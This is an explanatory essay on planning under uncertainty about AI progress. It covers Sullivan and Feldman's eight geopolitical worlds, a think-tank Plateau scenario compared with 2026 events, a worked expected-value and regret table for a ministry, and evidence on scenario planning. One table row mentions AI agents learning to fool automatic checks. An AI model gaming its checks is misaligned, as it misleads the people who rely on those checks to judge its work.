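In early 2026, Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who has built AI systems for the US government, described eight possible worlds in their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The eight worlds combine two possible answers to each of three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it be uneven and reach a limit? Will breakthroughs be hard or easy to copy? Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or mainly planning to imitate it?

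| World | Progress | Copying | China | What Sullivan and Feldman suggest for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project and tighten chip controls as far as possible. |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead and slow down where safety requires it. |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Keep up, and strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. |
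| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences, and invest in robotics. |
| 5 | Limited | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily and get AI into industry and the armed forces. |
| 6 | Limited | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for medicine, education and safety. |
| 7 | Limited | Easy | Racing | Pay to spread American AI abroad, perhaps with open models. |
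| 8 | Limited | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied AI the standard choice for global industry. |

Sullivan and Feldman ask officials to choose the world they think most likely and test each policy against it. Officials should then find out which policies also work in other worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do harm if they chose the wrong world. For example, chip export controls are valuable in the first of these worlds, but in the seventh the controls would do little and might slow the spread of American systems. An official who supports them is therefore assuming that AI is hard to copy.

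The three questions are less independent than the table suggests. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, so the second world might not last long. None of the questions covers how quickly firms adopt AI or whether investors keep paying for it. Sullivan and Feldman discuss money within individual worlds, such as the fifth, where they warn that investors may declare a bubble before AI reaches its potential, or keep spending long after the technology has matured.

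Two developments in 2026 favour the third and fourth worlds, though neither is conclusive. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which makes superintelligence seem more likely than it did in January. Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests that copying is fairly easy.

### A plateau that has not happened

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios for AI up to about 2029, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and how much control a few developers have over it. In one, the Plateau, AI largely stops improving.

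The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors, such as job losses and a crisis over Taiwan, and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations. Its staff discarded the combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into stories. They left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because they considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because they thought such futures unlikely. The stories therefore contain more trouble than a representative sample of futures would.

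The centre stopped adding new material in April 2025, so the Plateau's four assumptions can now be compared with events.

| Assumption in the Plateau | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities hit a ceiling as good training data runs out. | Wrong so far for work with checkable answers. Time horizons have reached 27 hours and are doubling faster than in 2025. |
| Agents struggle with long tasks and learn to fool automatic checks. | Partly right. Agents complete many long programming tasks but do much worse on work that is hard to score. |
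| Adoption takes years. | Right so far. About a quarter of American businesses use AI. |
| Funding dries up. | Not yet. The four largest cloud companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter, although AI shares have fallen and lenders want higher returns. |

The story was right that coding agents would become routine for programmers by mid-2026, but its prediction that talk of an AI arms race would largely have faded by the end of the year is plainly wrong.

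In the Plateau's gentler ending, AI shares collapse in 2027 because an enormous training run produces disappointing results. In reality, chip shares fell by more than a third from their June 2026 peak while AI was improving quickly. The centre considered including a global economic crisis as a factor but left it out of the nine questions because it saw a crisis mainly as a cause of slower progress, so a world with rapid progress and scarce money got little attention.

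A plateau could still come. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes four OECD scenarios for 2030 and treats them all as plausible. In one, progress stalls, perhaps because investment drops sharply, and AI systems in 2030 can do many tasks that take people hours but remain unreliable on longer ones. AI was already about that good in November 2026, and better than that at programming. Planners should therefore update what they mean by slow progress.

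### A decision with three trajectories

Suppose a ministry that handles benefit claims must decide how far to rebuild its work around AI without knowing how quickly AI will improve. It could sign long contracts now and stop recruiting caseworkers, automate one type of claim and add others if the results are good, or wait. On a fast path, AI can soon do most of the work. On an uneven path, it reads documents well but can't be trusted with disputed claims. On a slow path, it improves little.

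The numbers below are invented, and a higher number is better for the ministry.

| | Fast | Uneven | Slow | Average if the chances are 60%, 30%, 10% | Average if the chances are 50%, 30%, 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit everything | +100 | −20 | −80 | 46 | 28 | 80 |
| Build in stages | +60 | +20 | −10 | 41 | 34 | 40 |
| Wait | −50 | 0 | 0 | −30 | −25 | 150 |

The average weights each result by its chance. With the first set of chances, full commitment averages 0.6 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 46, the highest of any plan. If 10 percentage points move from fast progress to slow progress, building in stages has the highest average.

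Regret is the gap between what a choice earns on a path and what the best choice would have earned there. If progress is fast, the ministry that waited gets −50 when it could have had 100, a regret of 150. Building in stages has the smallest worst-case regret, 40, so a planner who doesn't know how likely each path is could choose it for that reason.

Suppose the chance of uneven progress stays at 30% and the chance of fast progress is p. Full commitment then averages 180p − 62 and staged commitment averages 70p − 1, so full commitment becomes the better choice when p is above about 55%.

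Anchoring does the most harm near that point. Suppose the evidence supports a 50% chance of fast progress, but the ministry has just heard a confident forecast of 70%. If the forecast pulls its estimate halfway, about as strongly as listing prices pulled the estate agents, the ministry will settle on 60%, commit everything, and lose 6 points on average. If the evidence supported only 30%, the same pull would raise the estimate to 50%, and the ministry would still rightly build in stages.

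Anchoring on slow progress can do much more harm than anchoring on fast progress. Waiting beats building in stages only if the chance of fast progress is below about 1%. A ministry convinced that fast progress is impossible will wait, and if the real chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, it will average −25 instead of the 34 it could have had. A ministry certain of fast progress would have committed everything and lost only 6 points. When slow progress is most likely, full commitment is the worse mistake. With chances of 10%, 30% and 60%, it does 50 points worse than building in stages, while waiting does 11 points worse.

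The payoffs matter as much as the probabilities. Suppose that early starters keep their lead, so building in stages earns only 40 on the fast path. Full commitment is then the better choice if fast progress is more than 47% likely. People who want a race to AGI and people who oppose it disagree partly about how much building in stages would earn on the fast path, because they disagree about whether a country that starts late can catch up.

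The table can also be used to work out the value of better information. With the second set of chances, the ministry would average 56 if it could learn the true path before choosing, 22 more than the best it can do without knowing. The ministry should therefore pay no more than 22 for forecasts and tests, and real ones are worth less because they are never certain.

### Stages, triggers and measures for every path

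A staged commitment divides a project into steps and lets the planner stop after any of them. A data-centre developer might secure the land and grid connection now and order chips each year as customers sign up. If demand is lower than expected, the developer still owns the site but hasn't bought chips that will soon be out of date. However, ordering later means waiting longer for chips when they are scarce. A ten-year contract that spreads out the payments is not a staged commitment if the buyer cannot cancel it, and many of the promises behind the AI boom appear to be contracts like this.

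The planner also has to decide in advance what evidence would change the plan. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest two triggers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that AI models mostly drafted and researchers checked. Anyone planning for a distant AGI should reconsider if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it has largely automated more than half of AI research.

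The first trigger may come soon. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about May 2027. A model that reached 80 hours on METR's tidier tasks might still fail at a real two-week project. Planners also need triggers for slower progress, such as time horizons that take a year to double or AI revenue that stays flat for several quarters.

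Sarma and colleagues warn against triggers that require a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests that their makers expected to last for years, and no single result changed policy much. Experts disagree about what such results mean, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. But officials who are free to interpret a trigger can explain it away or recognise it late, as Anthropic may have done with its own warning threshold. A ministry could set the date of a review and the evidence it will consider, and leave the decision open until then.

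The evidence needed before acting depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond as soon as a model shows a dangerous ability in tests, because an attacker won't wait for firms to adopt it. Help for workers can wait for signs of job losses, but setting up the programs that pay for it can't, because extending unemployment insurance or retraining takes years of legislation.

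Some measures are useful on every path. Sarma and colleagues include among these technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, and regular tracking of what models can do. A government testing team can check whether a new model makes hacking easier if progress is fast, or whether a hospital's diagnostic software works as its maker claims if progress is slow. These measures cost little compared with a data centre.

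A list of priorities meant to suit several trajectories can easily become too long. Sullivan and Feldman name computing power, energy, talent, research, manufacturing, risk management, the spread of American AI abroad, and alliances as priorities in most of their worlds, which covers nearly everything the US government already wanted. Investment in computing power should be limited, because if AI levels off and customers buy less than expected, the country will have built too many data centres. Sarma and colleagues add that planners can use the danger of being unprepared to justify almost any spending or rule. Burdensome early regulation may favour large companies and discourage research, and the inventions lost as a result cannot be counted.

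### What scenarios do to planners

Planners use several scenarios to avoid relying on a single story, but Montgomery and Nelson argue that officials often settle on one anyway. Officials are more likely to settle on a frightening scenario, because fear makes people neglect how unlikely something is. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who pointed out that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for one meant keeping weapons ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely.

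As a remedy, they advise writers to avoid heroic assumptions about technology and stay close to existing capabilities. But scenarios written that way in 2020 might have left out much of what AI can do in 2026.

Phadnis and colleagues have direct evidence that a single scenario sways experts. They ran workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing which roads, railways and ports to fund over 30 years. The experts first gave their own views. Each was then randomly assigned one of three or four scenarios, read about it, watched a video and discussed it with others who had the same one. After lunch the whole group saw all the scenarios.

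Experts at a workshop for an ocean port changed 71% of their judgements after working with one scenario. When a project looked useful in that scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% across all projects. When it looked wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% across all projects. The researchers had assigned the scenarios randomly, so an expert's scenario was not evidence of which future was more likely. Experts who were initially certain changed only 37% of their judgements. Scenarios may therefore have the least effect on the confident people who most need to reconsider.

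Scenarios can also make delay look responsible. Sullivan and Feldman want a plan ready for each of their eight worlds, and a department could spend years writing these plans. A minister who does not want to decide can always say it is too early to know which world has arrived. But Sarma and colleagues argue that experts may go on disagreeing until events settle the matter, and waiting is hardly ever the best choice in the ministry's table. Setting a date for the first stage of a project makes it harder to use scenarios to justify delay.

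Another problem is that eight boxes of the same size look equally likely. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 70% chance of superintelligence, an 80% chance that copying is easy and a 70% chance that China is racing. If the three questions are independent, the third world has a 39% chance and the sixth less than 2%. Choosing by the smallest regret also ignores the chances. If the ministry's chances were 80% for fast progress and 10% for each of the others, it would still choose stages and average 49, when full commitment would average 70. Sullivan and Feldman avoid this by asking officials to assign probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. The Centre for Future Generations calls its scenarios "not predictive", which is honest but leaves readers to guess how likely each one is.

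A set of scenarios can also be unbalanced without appearing so. If even the slowest scenario assumes rapid progress, readers who pick the middle one will think they are being moderate.

### Whether scenario planning improves results

Nobody has convincingly shown that organisations do better when they use scenarios. Frith and Tapinos (2020) found that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely offers sound evidence of how the steps it recommends produce particular results. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies of scenario planning and concluded that the subject needed more research, drawing on a broader base of evidence.

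The success stories are mostly anecdotes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union that depended on the energy company Enron. Its managers considered a future without Enron and reduced their reliance on it, so the credit union survived Enron's collapse in 2001. That same year, the delivery company UPS bought a chain of more than 3,500 shops because of a scenario about a deregulated world market. Such articles are less likely to include organisations that prepared carefully for futures that never came.

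One field study linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that successful firms may be more likely to use scenario planning. They found only three earlier experiments, all with students. In one, business students became less sure of their estimates after using scenarios, and in another, psychology students became more sure. In the third, scenarios made students less sensitive to how a question was worded.

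Their own workshops, with experienced professionals, are better evidence. Seeing several scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. At the ocean port, their average confidence was 81% both before and after. But at a federal agency, the share of recommendations for the least flexible option, a commitment to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50% after the experts saw all the scenarios. Support for a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. The workshops had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from a day of discussion, or from a questionnaire that pointed out which options were flexible. The experts also didn't have to answer for their advice, as a board or a minister would.

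The workshops therefore suggest that scenarios lead planners to commit in stages, but not that those planners end up better off. A single outcome cannot show whether they do, either. If a ministry builds in stages and AI then advances quickly, it will earn 60 instead of 100 and critics will call it timid, even though building in stages was the right choice given a 50% chance of fast progress.
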